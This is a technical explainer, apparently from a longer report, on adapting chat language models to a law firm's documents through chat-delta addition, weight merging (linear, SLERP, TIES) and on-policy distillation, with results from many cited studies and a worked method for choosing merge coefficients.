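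The original Llama 3 chat model included the exact reference answer in its response to 19 percent of news questions. Training the chat model directly on the news raised this to 22 percent, and using the sum of the two half-deltas raised it to 27 percent. On unrelated questions, direct training lowered the share from 34 to 22 percent, while the sum kept it at 34. The sum also maintained or improved Mistral's and Gemma's scores on unrelated questions. On news questions, it beat direct training by 1 point for Mistral and matched it for Gemma.

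Some of the benefit came from weakening the chat delta rather than from training on the news. Fleshman and Van Durme found that weakening the delta in the original Llama 3 chat model, with no new training, improved its answers to the unrelated questions. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning hides some of what a model learned in pretraining. Their scoring may exaggerate the effect, since it gives full credit to any response that contains the answer, however long or badly organized.

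The researchers also tested the models with retrieval, as the law firm would use them. When a keyword search supplied one article per question, the Llama 3 chat model gave exact answers to 54 percent of the news questions, and the sum gave exact answers to 59 percent. When the researchers supplied the correct article every time, the figures were 58 and 64 percent. This suggests that domain training can help a model interpret a document it has been given. But the researchers did not run the same test on a chat model with a half-strength delta and no news training, so the weaker delta could account for part of the gain.

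Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best coefficient was usually near 1. They added the Llama 3 chat delta to the Llama 3.1 base models at coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5. Most scores changed only slightly around their peak, so small errors in the coefficient had little effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to. *RE-Adapt* measured only question answering, which a half-strength delta can support. Cao and colleagues tested a wider range of skills, but on models without domain training. Neither study tested refusals, which suffered most at 0.5 in the Chinese experiments. The firm should start at 1, try values such as 0.8 and 1.1, and include refusals and word limits in its tests. It should consider 0.5 only if it also plans to instruction-tune the model.

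### Tool use, mathematics and reasoning

Post-training now teaches much more than conversation, including skills the law firm's assistant needs, such as writing commands for the document search. Cao and colleagues tested whether adding the delta transfers such skills. They added the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base model and compared the result with the official Llama 3.1 chat model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues independently ran the same experiment in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), and also added the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3 base model.

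Both teams found that instruction following transferred completely. At 8 billion weights, the model with the older delta scored 72.3 on IFEval against the official model's 71.5 in the first study, and 83.3 against 80.5 in the second. On competition mathematics problems, however, it scored far below the official Llama 3.1 chat model in both studies, at about 29 or 30 percent against about 50. When Lin and colleagues added the newer delta to the older base model, the resulting model scored 44.7, well above the older chat model's 28.8. The mathematical skill had come mostly from Meta's newer post-training, so it transferred with the newer delta.

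The delta can also supply tool use, but only about as good as that of the chat model it came from. On one test of calling other software, the 8-billion-weight model with the older delta scored 51.9, slightly above the older chat model's 48.9 but far below the newer one's 82.1. These experiments show that the adapted model and the chat model needn't always come from exactly the same base model, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have different base weights. But when Jindal and colleagues exchanged deltas between two generations of a small Qwen model, they recovered very little, so a mismatch is a last resort.

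Cao and colleagues propose a formula that predicts the resulting model's score by adding the old chat model's score to the new base model's and subtracting the old base model's. The formula explained over 99 percent of the variation across more than 500 scores, but that figure overstates its precision, because scores on different tests vary so widely that even a rough forecast would track them. For the 8-billion-weight model on IFEval, the formula gives 58.5, almost 14 points below the actual score, so a firm can't use it instead of testing.

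Domain training before the addition can also damage tool use. Cao and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a single document that was new to them, added the matching chat delta and asked 60 questions about the document. Both sizes went from 0 to 76.7 percent correct. The smaller model's score on another tool-calling test fell from 67.9 to 56.5, and its programming score fell from 69.5 to 60.4. A firm that checked only IFEval would have missed these losses, because the model's score on that test rose from 71.5 to 73.9. The 70-billion-weight model lost only 4.4 points on tool calling and 1.2 on programming. Cao and colleagues suggest several causes for the losses, including imperfect transfer, variation in the tests and a training run without a final annealing phase.

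#### Long reasoning

In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer long reasoning to a Japanese model. They subtracted the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a version of it fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and added the difference to a Japanese model with the same architecture. With the full difference added, the Japanese model's correct answers on 30 competition problems rose from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. s1-32B itself solved 9 and 14. Gains grew steadily as the fraction of the difference added rose to 0.75, then leveled off.

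This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers ran the test once and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favors models that write long traces full of numbers. Their reasoning model had learned from examples alone, so the experiment doesn't show that what a model learns through long reinforcement learning transfers equally well.

### How much domain training the delta tolerates

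A delta is suited to the base model it came from, and continued pretraining moves the adapted model's weights away from that base. Lin and colleagues studied the effect with OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. The first stage of pretraining used general web text, and the second added high-quality and specialist material, including mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 math examples, calculated the delta for each, and added it to the other four. The table shows the percentage of grade-school math problems that two of the checkpoints then solved.

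| Source of the fine-tuning delta | Added to the end of stage 1 | Added to the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, after 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, after 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1 | 60.4 (its own) | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, after 6,000 steps | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| End of stage 2 | 24.0 | 75.5 (its own) |

The law firm's plan resembles the entry of 70.3, where the researchers take the delta from just before a round of further pretraining and add it just after. This gave about half the improvement of fine-tuning the later checkpoint directly. A delta that no longer fits the model can be worse than none. One taken 600,000 steps into stage 1, about two-thirds of the way through, cut the score from 65.5 to 17.3. These deltas came from training on mathematics alone, so a broad chat delta may behave differently.

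Further training can fix a poor fit. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had scored 17.3 on the same math examples, its score rose to 78.7, higher than fine-tuning achieved without a borrowed delta. They also found that starting from a model with a delta usually made fine-tuning faster.

#### Results from 2026

Two language projects tested chat deltas after real continued pretraining. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of text about Hong Kong and in Cantonese, Written Chinese and English. Almost three passes through the text came to about 2.2 billion tokens, close to the size of the law firm's files. With the delta, the 8-billion-weight model scored about 3 percent higher than Alibaba's official version on a set of Hong Kong and general knowledge tests. The 30B-A3B model, a mixture of experts, scored 1.9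 points lower than the official model that supplied its delta. Most of that loss was on the English MMLU, where the model had trouble ending about 4 percent of its responses.

The two models also had different donors, as the larger one's delta came from a version that Alibaba had trained specifically for reasoning. The design, the donor or the domain training could have caused the endless answers. In one example, the smaller model still reasoned in Simplified Chinese, like the official version, even though pretraining had used mostly Traditional characters. The delta appears to transfer the donor's way of reasoning, so the firm should read the reasoning traces as well as the answers.

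The delta still helped after a much longer training run. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on 47.9 billion tokens to improve their Estonian. They then fine-tuned the models on 766,000 instruction examples, applied preference tuning, and finally added each model's original chat delta. Scores on an Estonian version of IFEval rose from 51.7 to 61.4 for Llama and from 46.7 to 56.1 for Apertus. Llama's score on national school exams also rose, from 50.9 to 63.3. This agrees with the Chinese experiments, where the delta helped most on top of instruction tuning.

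Token count is therefore a poor predictor of whether a delta will still work on an adapted base model. Only about a quarter of the main Estonian mix was Estonian. The rest was English, code, mathematics and text with added instructions, which would have kept the model closer to its starting point. Training on 2 billion tokens of pure case files at a high learning rate might move the weights that matter for conversation further than a longer but more varied run.

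#### Measuring the distance

Wang measured this more directly. After continued pretraining, the code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the original base weights, compared with above 0.99 for official chat models. Wang also blended models with their base versions in varying proportions and measured the loss on encyclopedia text. For most chat models, the loss never rose above the chat model's own. For the small code and mathematics models, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of at least 800 on average.

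Wang's measurements show that heavy continued pretraining can take a model to a region where changes that work near the original base model may no longer work. They don't prove that a chat delta would fail, because Wang did not add one to any of these models. Loss also rose substantially when the smallest Llama chat model was blended with its own base version, which fits Jindal and colleagues' warning that deltas are less dependable in small models.

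Researchers have not found a threshold for when such transfers succeed, and *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) calls the question open. In its preliminary results, a transferred delta worked more reliably when it pointed in the same direction as the delta from direct training. But a team has to do the direct training it hoped to avoid in order to calculate that similarity.

The law firm can find its own limit more cheaply by saving a checkpoint every 100 million tokens, adding the chat delta to each one and running the same short set of tests on refusals, word limits, search commands and the case files. If search commands start to fail after 800 million tokens while answers about the files are still improving, the firm can restart from the last good checkpoint with a lower learning rate or more general text. If the search commands fail only slightly more often, it can finish the run and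 repair them with a little instruction tuning.

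## Averaging the adapted chat model with the original

If a developer has published only the chat version of its model, the law firm can't calculate a chat delta. But the firm can continue pretraining the chat model on its case files and then average the adapted model's weights with the original's. Averaging loses part of what the model learned from the files but recovers some of the chat behavior it lost during pretraining. The calculation takes minutes and needs no data. Crisostomi (2026) notes in *Model Merging* that developers often average models for this purpose, but that researchers have studied it less systematically than other kinds of merging.

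### Linear interpolation

The simplest average lies on a straight line between the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}$$

The merge coefficient α is the adapted model's share of the average. Suppose the original chat model has the weights (1.3, 1.8) and training on the files changes them to (1.5, 2.8). With α = 0.3, the first weight becomes 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.36 and the second becomes 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 2.1.

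The same formula can also be written as the original chat model plus a fraction of the domain delta:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{adapted}}-\theta_{\text{chat}})$$

In the example, the domain delta is (0.2, 1.0), and the merge adds 30 percent of it, or (0.06, 0.3).

Adding a chat delta at full strength keeps the whole domain delta, which comes from a base model with no chat behavior to damage. When chat training comes first, the domain delta contains both knowledge of the files and damage to the chat behavior, so averaging can reduce the damage only by reducing the knowledge too. But averaging doesn't require a base model, and lowering the coefficient to zero restores the original chat model. The firm can therefore always find a setting that preserves the assistant's behavior, although it may preserve little of the new knowledge.

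Averaging can keep a larger share of the benefit of adaptation than of the damage, because a model's loss usually rises slowly near its own weights and faster farther away. Suppose the damage to chat behavior grows with the square of the distance from the original model, and the remaining error on the case files grows with the square of the distance from the adapted one. A merged model that keeps a fraction α of the weight change then has α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the benefit. Keeping 30 percent of the change (α = 0.3) gives 9 percent of the damage and 51 percent of the benefit.

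Real models are less regular than this, as Wang showed by blending small code and mathematics models with their base versions, so the firm has to test the merged models.

### Spherical interpolation and TIES

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{chat}}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{adapted}},\qquad \cos\Omega=\frac{\theta_{\text{chat}}\cdot\theta_{\text{adapted}}}{\lVert\theta_{\text{chat}}\rVert\,\lVert\theta_{\text{adapted}}\rVert}$$

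Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, with each set treated as an arrow drawn from zero. In the example, Ω is about 7.7 degrees, and a coefficient of 0.3 gives (1.363, 2.104), almost the same result as straight-line averaging.

Lyu, Peng and colleagues explain in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) that SLERP aims to preserve the overall size of the weights. A plain average of two weight vectors of equal length is shorter than either one, unless they point in the same direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, it is only about 0.25 percent shorter. At 0.6, which is within the range Wang measured for the code and mathematics models, it is about 11 percent shorter. The choice between SLERP and a plain average therefore matters mainly after heavy training.

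TIES merging deals with a different problem, weights that the two models have moved in opposite directions. It compares both models with a common ancestor, normally the base model:

1. Subtract the ancestor's weights from each model to get one delta per model.
2. Trim each delta by keeping the largest changes, such as the top 75 percent, and setting the rest to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
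4. Average only the changes with that sign and ignore the others.
5. Add the result to the ancestor, scaled by a coefficient if necessary.

With the base weights (1.0, 2.0) from the earlier example, the original chat model's delta is (0.3, −0.2) and the adapted model's is (0.5, 0.8). If both models have equal shares and the firm skips the trimming, TIES averages the two changes to the first weight to 0.4, because they have the same sign. The changes to the second weight have opposite signs and a positive total, so TIES keeps the 0.8 and drops the −0.2. The result is (1.4, 2.8), while a plain average gives (1.4, 2.3). TIES preserves the new knowledge here but discards a change from post-training that could have contributed to a refusal.

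TIES is less useful to a firm without a base model. The firm would have to use the original chat model as the ancestor, so that model's own delta would be zero everywhere. TIES would then have no conflicts to resolve and would only trim the domain delta. A plain average may also be enough when the models are similar. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, chose a plain average for that reason when they built an assistant for schools in Tajikistan.

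### BioMistral and Llama-3-SEC

BioMistral, released in 2024, was an early specialist model built this way. Its developers continued pretraining a Mistral chat model on articles from PubMed Central, an archive of medical research, and tried merging the result with the original. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed the same approach for German medicine in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* and used BioMistral as a baseline. On four German medical tests, BioMistral averaged 43.6 percent without merging and 48.2 percent with it. A Mistral chat model with no medical training scored higher, at 49.7 percent, probably because BioMistral had learned from mostly English text.

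In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024), Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues used TIES on a much larger model, Llama-3-SEC. They worked at Arcee AI, which makes MergeKit, a widely used program for merging models. They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with only one token of general text for every 70 tokens of filings. The version they released was trained on 20 billion tokens.

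The training lowered the model's scores on all four collections of general tests, and merging recovered much of the loss. The merged model predicted SEC filings slightly worse than the unmerged one but better than the original. On questions that combine tables and text, only the merged model improved noticeably. On classifying financial statements, the unmerged model was nearly perfect, and merging made it somewhat less accurate.

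Before merging, Llama-3-SEC had become better at predicting general text, including code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, but its general test scores had fallen. Similarly, Jindal and colleagues' chat model kept its knowledge after training on news but became worse at producing the required answers. Averaging suits this kind of damage because the original model still has the missing behavior. However, the tests for Llama-3-SEC did not cover refusals or instructions such as word limits.

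Siriwardhana and colleagues also varied the merge coefficient by layer, giving the adapted model a share of a quarter in the first layers, half in the middle and a quarter or less at the end. They used the Llama 3 base model as the common ancestor, so a firm with only a chat checkpoint could not copy the method exactly.

### The German medical studies

#### April 2026

In the April study, Doll and colleagues tested whether a small specialist model could compete with a larger general one that hospitals would find harder to run on their own machines. They trained a classifier to find medical pages in a large German web collection, which yielded 7.3 million documents. They then trained three chat models on two passes through this text and merged each with its original version using SLERP. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four German medical tests.

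| Model | Original chat model | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Merging preserved the gains in all three models. The researchers then had an AI judge compare written answers to medical questions. The judge preferred the merged Qwen model's answers to the original's in 66 percent of comparisons. The small Qwen model's share of wins against the original 24-billion-weight model rose from 9 to 31 percent.

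The merged 24-billion-parameter model was a worse assistant than the original chat model, even though its average multiple-choice score was 3 points higher. A team that looked only at those scores would have released the wrong model. The researchers had not adjusted the merge settings for a model of this size, which they suspect may partly explain the result.

Merging also left new faults in the smaller models. The researchers used another AI model to look for faults in 216 answers from each model. The original Mistral 7B mixed languages in 12 answers and the merged version in 207. Qwen did not develop this problem. After adaptation, both 7-billion-weight models less often invented facts, left things out or contradicted themselves, but they became much wordier. The researchers attribute this to the long documents in the training text. An English-language law firm's assistant is unlikely to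 switch languages, but pleadings are also long, and merging may not remove their style from its answers.

#### November 2026

The November study compared how quickly eight chat models gained style and knowledge. Doll and colleagues used 9.5 billion tokens of text and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They merged 18 checkpoints of each model with its original using SLERP.

The merged models made 90 percent of their total gain in an AI judge's preference after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and 90 percent of their gain in accuracy on medical exam questions after a median of 3.5 billion. The second figure covers only six models, because accuracy in the other two did not improve steadily enough to fit a reliable curve. In five of the six, preference reached the 90 percent point first. The statistical test gave p = 0.06, meaning that if the two kinds of gain took equally long, chance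 would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time.

Other measurements support the finding. When the judge scored qualities separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising in step with the exam scores. The researchers also measured, without a judge, how much the models' word choice had changed. In the five models where this change clearly leveled off, it reached 90 percent of its total after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. On medical conversations scored against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished above their originals, the same two that had gained most clearly on exams.

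A model can therefore sound like an expert before it has an expert's knowledge. If the law firm's lawyers compared answers by general impression, they might see most of the improvement after one pass through the firm's 2 billion tokens, even though the model had more facts to learn. To test what the model has learned, the firm needs questions about the files with known answers.

The study also gives good evidence that averaging can reverse some forgetting. The table shows the percentage of grade-school math problems, translated into German, that each of the four Qwen3 models solved.

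| Model | Original chat model | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Merging recovered all of the lost performance in three models and over half of it in the largest. The two smallest merged models did far better than either of the models they combined, possibly because the medical text improved their German while the original weights restored their arithmetic. Across five general tests, each of the eight merged models had an average score at least as high as its original's.

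These tests gave each model a worked example first and did not measure refusals or instruction following. The researchers also used only one merge setting. The adapted model's share rose from 0 at the input to 1 at the output in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and fell from 1 to 0 in the feed-forward layers between them. The share averaged about a half in both types of layer. Because the study used only this setting, it can't show whether a different average share, or the same share in every layer, would have worked better.

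### Thomson: long training and a small merge coefficient

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and the closest to the law firm's problem. It describes models for legal, tax and news work that the publisher Thomson Reuters announced in August 2026. The team started from two of Alibaba's post-trained models, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights and a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion. Before training them on documents, the team adjusted the values the models expressed on contested political topics. These adjusted models are the "originals" used in the averaging.

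#### The training text

The team selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. They fell into three roughly equal parts:

- Proprietary text, including case law, statutes, contracts, regulatory filings and decades of news.
- Synthetic text, in which a language model had rewritten those documents in other formats, some of them resembling the tasks an assistant performs.
- Replay data, made up of general web text, mathematics, code, text in several languages and a few instructions.

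Carefully selected replay data raised programming scores by an average of 5.4 points compared with replay data from a public collection. The team also found that methods it developed on base models worked on post-trained models, provided it merged the post-trained models afterwards. A firm could therefore test its data preparation on a small open base model before training the chat model.

#### Milder training did not help

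Besides merging, the team tested low-rank training, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each method reduced forgetting but weakened learning of the new domain to a similar extent. The team then gave these models its usual post-training and compared them with a model that had the same post-training but no continued pretraining. None of the models trained with these milder methods was better than that model in either the domain or general abilities.

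The team then varied three settings together, while keeping the amount of post-training fixed:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.000002, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002 |
| Training tokens | 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion |
| Adapted model's share of the merge | From 0.1 to 1 |

Chen and colleagues roughly estimate how far training moves the weights by multiplying the learning rate by the number of tokens, and they call the result strength. The strongest run in the table has 100 times the strength of the weakest. Strong training followed by a small merge coefficient consistently did better than mild training, both in the domain and on general tests. With suitable coefficients, the strongly trained models also beat the model without continued pretraining on both measures.

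This is surprising, because a low learning rate and a small merge coefficient both keep the final weights close to the original. The German results suggest a possible explanation. If a model learns the style of a field before most of its facts, a short run may end when the model has learned mainly style. A long run teaches it more facts, and averaging then scales down the facts and the style together. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

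*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, lower learning rates and smaller batches caused little forgetting, with comparable gains on the new task. But those experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which may require smaller changes to the weights than learning facts from billions of tokens of documents. The firm can follow that advice when it tunes the model on conversations, but the advice may not apply to training on the case files.

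#### How far the result applies

The developers ran the evaluation themselves and chose which abilities counted as general. The large model's legal average was 78.4, compared with 73.3 for Alibaba's version, and its general average was 76.7, compared with 73.5. The final models' scores also include the effects of later preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the documents. The comparison with fixed post-training is better evidence of the documents' effect.

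The team reported mild forgetting only in programming. The large model's score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, but it had already dropped to 40.9 after the team adjusted the model's values, before training it on any of the documents. Continued pretraining also weakened the models' handling of very long texts. The team tried a separate training stage to restore this ability, but dropped that stage because merging and the later post-training recovered most of the loss. A law firm should therefore include long contracts in its tests.

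The firm's own training would be much weaker. One pass through 2 billion tokens at the highest learning rate in the table has a strength of 40,000, the same as the weakest of Thomson's settings. This comparison is rough because the measure ignores batch size. Each of Thomson's training steps covered about 4.2 million tokens, and with smaller batches the firm would take more steps through the same text. Even so, a small coefficient may not suit the firm's model. If training has barely changed the weights, a merge with a coefficient of 0.2 may retain almost nothing the model learned from the files.

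### Choosing the coefficient on held-out tests

Published coefficients vary widely, partly because researchers optimize for different things. Liashkov and colleagues trained the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text, almost exactly the size of the law firm's files. They instruction-tuned the resulting models on 40,000 examples and averaged them with Google's chat models. The best share for the adapted model was about 0.8, which raised the average score on Tajik tests from 56.4 to 58.2 percent for the model with 12 billion weights and from 62.3 to 63.8 percent for the one with 27 billion.

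They chose this share using only multiple-choice tests in Tajik, which didn't measure whether the model refused harmful requests or followed detailed instructions. The adapted model had also gone through its own instruction tuning, so it depended less on Google's chat weights.

Lyu and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model on hospital notes and medical literature, then averaged the resulting clinical model with Meta's chat model. The shares given here are the clinical model's, converted from the chat model's shares that they reported. With SLERP, a share of 0.6 gave the best average medical score, 70.4 percent, compared with 69.0 for the clinical model and 68.5 for the chat model. A share of 0.3 scored 69.7 and kept 98 percent of the chat model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The clinical model scored less than half as high as the chat model on that test.

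Because the clinical model came from a base model, this merge shrinks both the domain delta and the chat delta, as in *RE-Adapt*. In the chat-first order, the merge shrinks only the domain delta. The best shares may therefore differ, but the firm can use the same method to find its own:

1. Write the tests before merging, and divide them into a development set for choosing the coefficient and a final set for the chosen model.
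2. Decide how much loss of chat behavior is acceptable, with separate limits for refusals, word limits, search commands and long documents.
3. Make plain averages at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, and test them along with the original and the fully adapted model.
4. Discard every version that exceeds any of the limits.
5. Choose the remaining version that answers the most questions about the case files correctly.
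6. Try nearby coefficients, and SLERP if the model has changed a lot.
7. Run the final tests once on the chosen model.

Merging models takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues produced nine merged models in 40 minutes on a single processor, while instruction-tuning one model took over 18 hours. Testing takes more, but the tests used during development can be small. Chen and colleagues used 10 to 15 percent of the examples from their general benchmarks during development, then evaluated the finished models on a fuller set.

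Suppose the firm gets these invented scores, in percent, and will accept a loss of no more than 2 points on either measure of behavior:

| Merge coefficient | Correct answers about the files | Word limits obeyed | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 12 | 80 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 80 | 98 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 78 | 97 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 71 | 91 |
| 1 (fully adapted) | 42 | 50 | 70 |

The firm should choose a mixing weight of 0.4 and then try 0.3 and 0.5. Separate limits on the three scores prevent good answers about the files from making up for a loss of safety. If the firm averaged the scores, 0.4 would beat 0.2 and 0.6 by only a few points, and a different mix of tests could put 0.6 first despite its weaker refusals.

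Small differences in score between neighboring coefficients may be due to chance. With 200 questions about the files and a score near 35 percent, the standard error is about 3.4 points. The firm can compare two merged models more precisely by giving them the same questions and counting the ones that only one model answers correctly. It should also read some of the answers, since the language mixing in the German study would not have shown up in a multiple-choice score.

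The best coefficient may change if the firm trains the model further after merging. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two merged models on five clinical writing tasks. The SLERP merge beat the clinical model on all five, but the plain average did slightly worse than the clinical model on two. The two merges used different coefficients, so this doesn't prove that SLERP is the better method. The firm could make merges with two or three promising coefficients and run a short version of the later training on each before choosing one.

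A single coefficient is easy to find by hand, but a firm that trained separate models on litigation files, contracts and correspondence would need one for each. *OptiMer* (2026) automates this search with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier combinations to choose the next one to try. It adds a weighted chat delta and several weighted domain deltas to a base model, but a firm with only a chat model could search over domain deltas in the same way.

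If every useful coefficient exceeds one of the limits, the firm can repeat the training with more replay data, or accept a merge with slightly damaged behavior and repair that behavior with new chat training.

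## Retraining conversational behavior after adaptation

A merged model, or one with an added chat delta, may still exceed word limits or make faulty searches. The law firm can then retrain it for chat with instruction tuning on general requests, preference tuning on pairs of answers, or on-policy distillation, in which the adapted model writes answers and the original chat model scores every token. All three methods change the weights again, so each can erase some of what the model learned from the case files.

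### What each method needs

The table assumes 25,600 requests, answers of 1,000 tokens, and a model with 8 billion weights on one A100 processor at the speed used in earlier estimates.

| | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | General requests with good answers | General requests, each with a better and a worse answer | General requests only |
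| Teacher | A person or model that writes the answers beforehand | A person or model that ranks the answers beforehand | The original chat model, running throughout training |
| Approximate processor time | 3 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |

In these times, generating or scoring a token counts as a third of the computation of training on one. The times exclude producing the answers and rankings for the first two methods. They are also too low for distillation, because processors are much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. Even so, all three methods take little time compared with the 214 hours of continued pretraining on the files, so the choice should depend mainly on the data and the teacher.

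Distillation requires the least from the firm, which can use a public collection of prompts and already has the original chat model to serve as the teacher. The teacher must supply a probability for every token, so an outside model that returns only text can't be used. The teacher and student should also share a vocabulary.

### Why a model's own answers do less damage

On-policy text is text generated by the current version of the model being trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such text reduces forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one task at a time: following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. For instruction tuning, they used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and for reinforcement learning, they rewarded each model's own correct answers.

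The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and trained task | Instruction tuning: gain | Instruction tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
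| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The two rows on instructions are closest to the firm's repair. Training on another model's answers improved instruction following the most, but it lowered Llama's performance elsewhere by almost 28 points. A smaller learning rate reduced this forgetting, but it also reduced the gain in instruction following, even with more passes through the data.

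Reinforcement learning differs from instruction tuning in other ways, so the researchers removed those differences one at a time. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except when they trained Llama on instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm learned less but still forgot little. That left training on on-policy answers, which the model generates itself, as the main cause of the low forgetting.

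The answers also had to be regenerated during training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that forgetting was still severe when they trained on answers generated once from the starting model, but that models forgot little or nothing when the team generated new answers at the start of each pass. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, saved the original model's answers once, and their model lost only 4 points on IFEval. They used those answers as replay while the model learned something else, whereas Chen, Razin and colleagues used generated answers to teach the new task and kept only the correct ones.

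To explain the result, they compare two directions of the KL divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, distinguishes by where the samples come from. Instruction tuning minimizes the forward divergence, whose samples come from the target answers. It raises the probability of each target answer, even one the model would never have written, and so lowers the probability of other answers. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, whose samples come from the model, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

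In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, minimizing the forward divergence took probability from the old curve, while minimizing the reverse divergence left it largely intact. The opposite happened when the simulated model had only a single curve. The researchers argue that real language models resemble the two-curve case. A damaged chat model probably does too, since it still follows some instructions.

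The same property limits what these methods can teach. Thinking Machines notes that a model without domain knowledge may give the relevant tokens almost no probability, so it never writes them and training has nothing to reinforce. The firm therefore still has to train the model on its files before it can use on-policy training to restore the assistant's conversational behavior.

### How on-policy distillation works

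The adapted model is the student, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the chat model as it was before adaptation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of requests, and the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the same answers and gives its own probability for each token. It generates nothing, so this takes a single pass.
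3. The software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. The result, with its sign reversed, is the token's reward.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The updated student then answers the next batch.

On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

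Here π_θ is the student's probability, and x₁ to x_t are the request and the answer so far. Suppose a lawyer asks for a one-sentence summary of a delivery clause, and the student has just finished the first sentence. It has three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log difference | Reward if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of turn | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| "Furthermore" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 | −2.48 |
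| "This" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

If the student writes "Furthermore", that token gets a reward of −2.48 and becomes less likely. If the student stops instead, the end marker gets a reward of +1.10. The divergence is the average of the three log differences, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.30 × (−1.10) + 0.60 × 2.48 + 0.10 × 0.69 ≈ 1.23.

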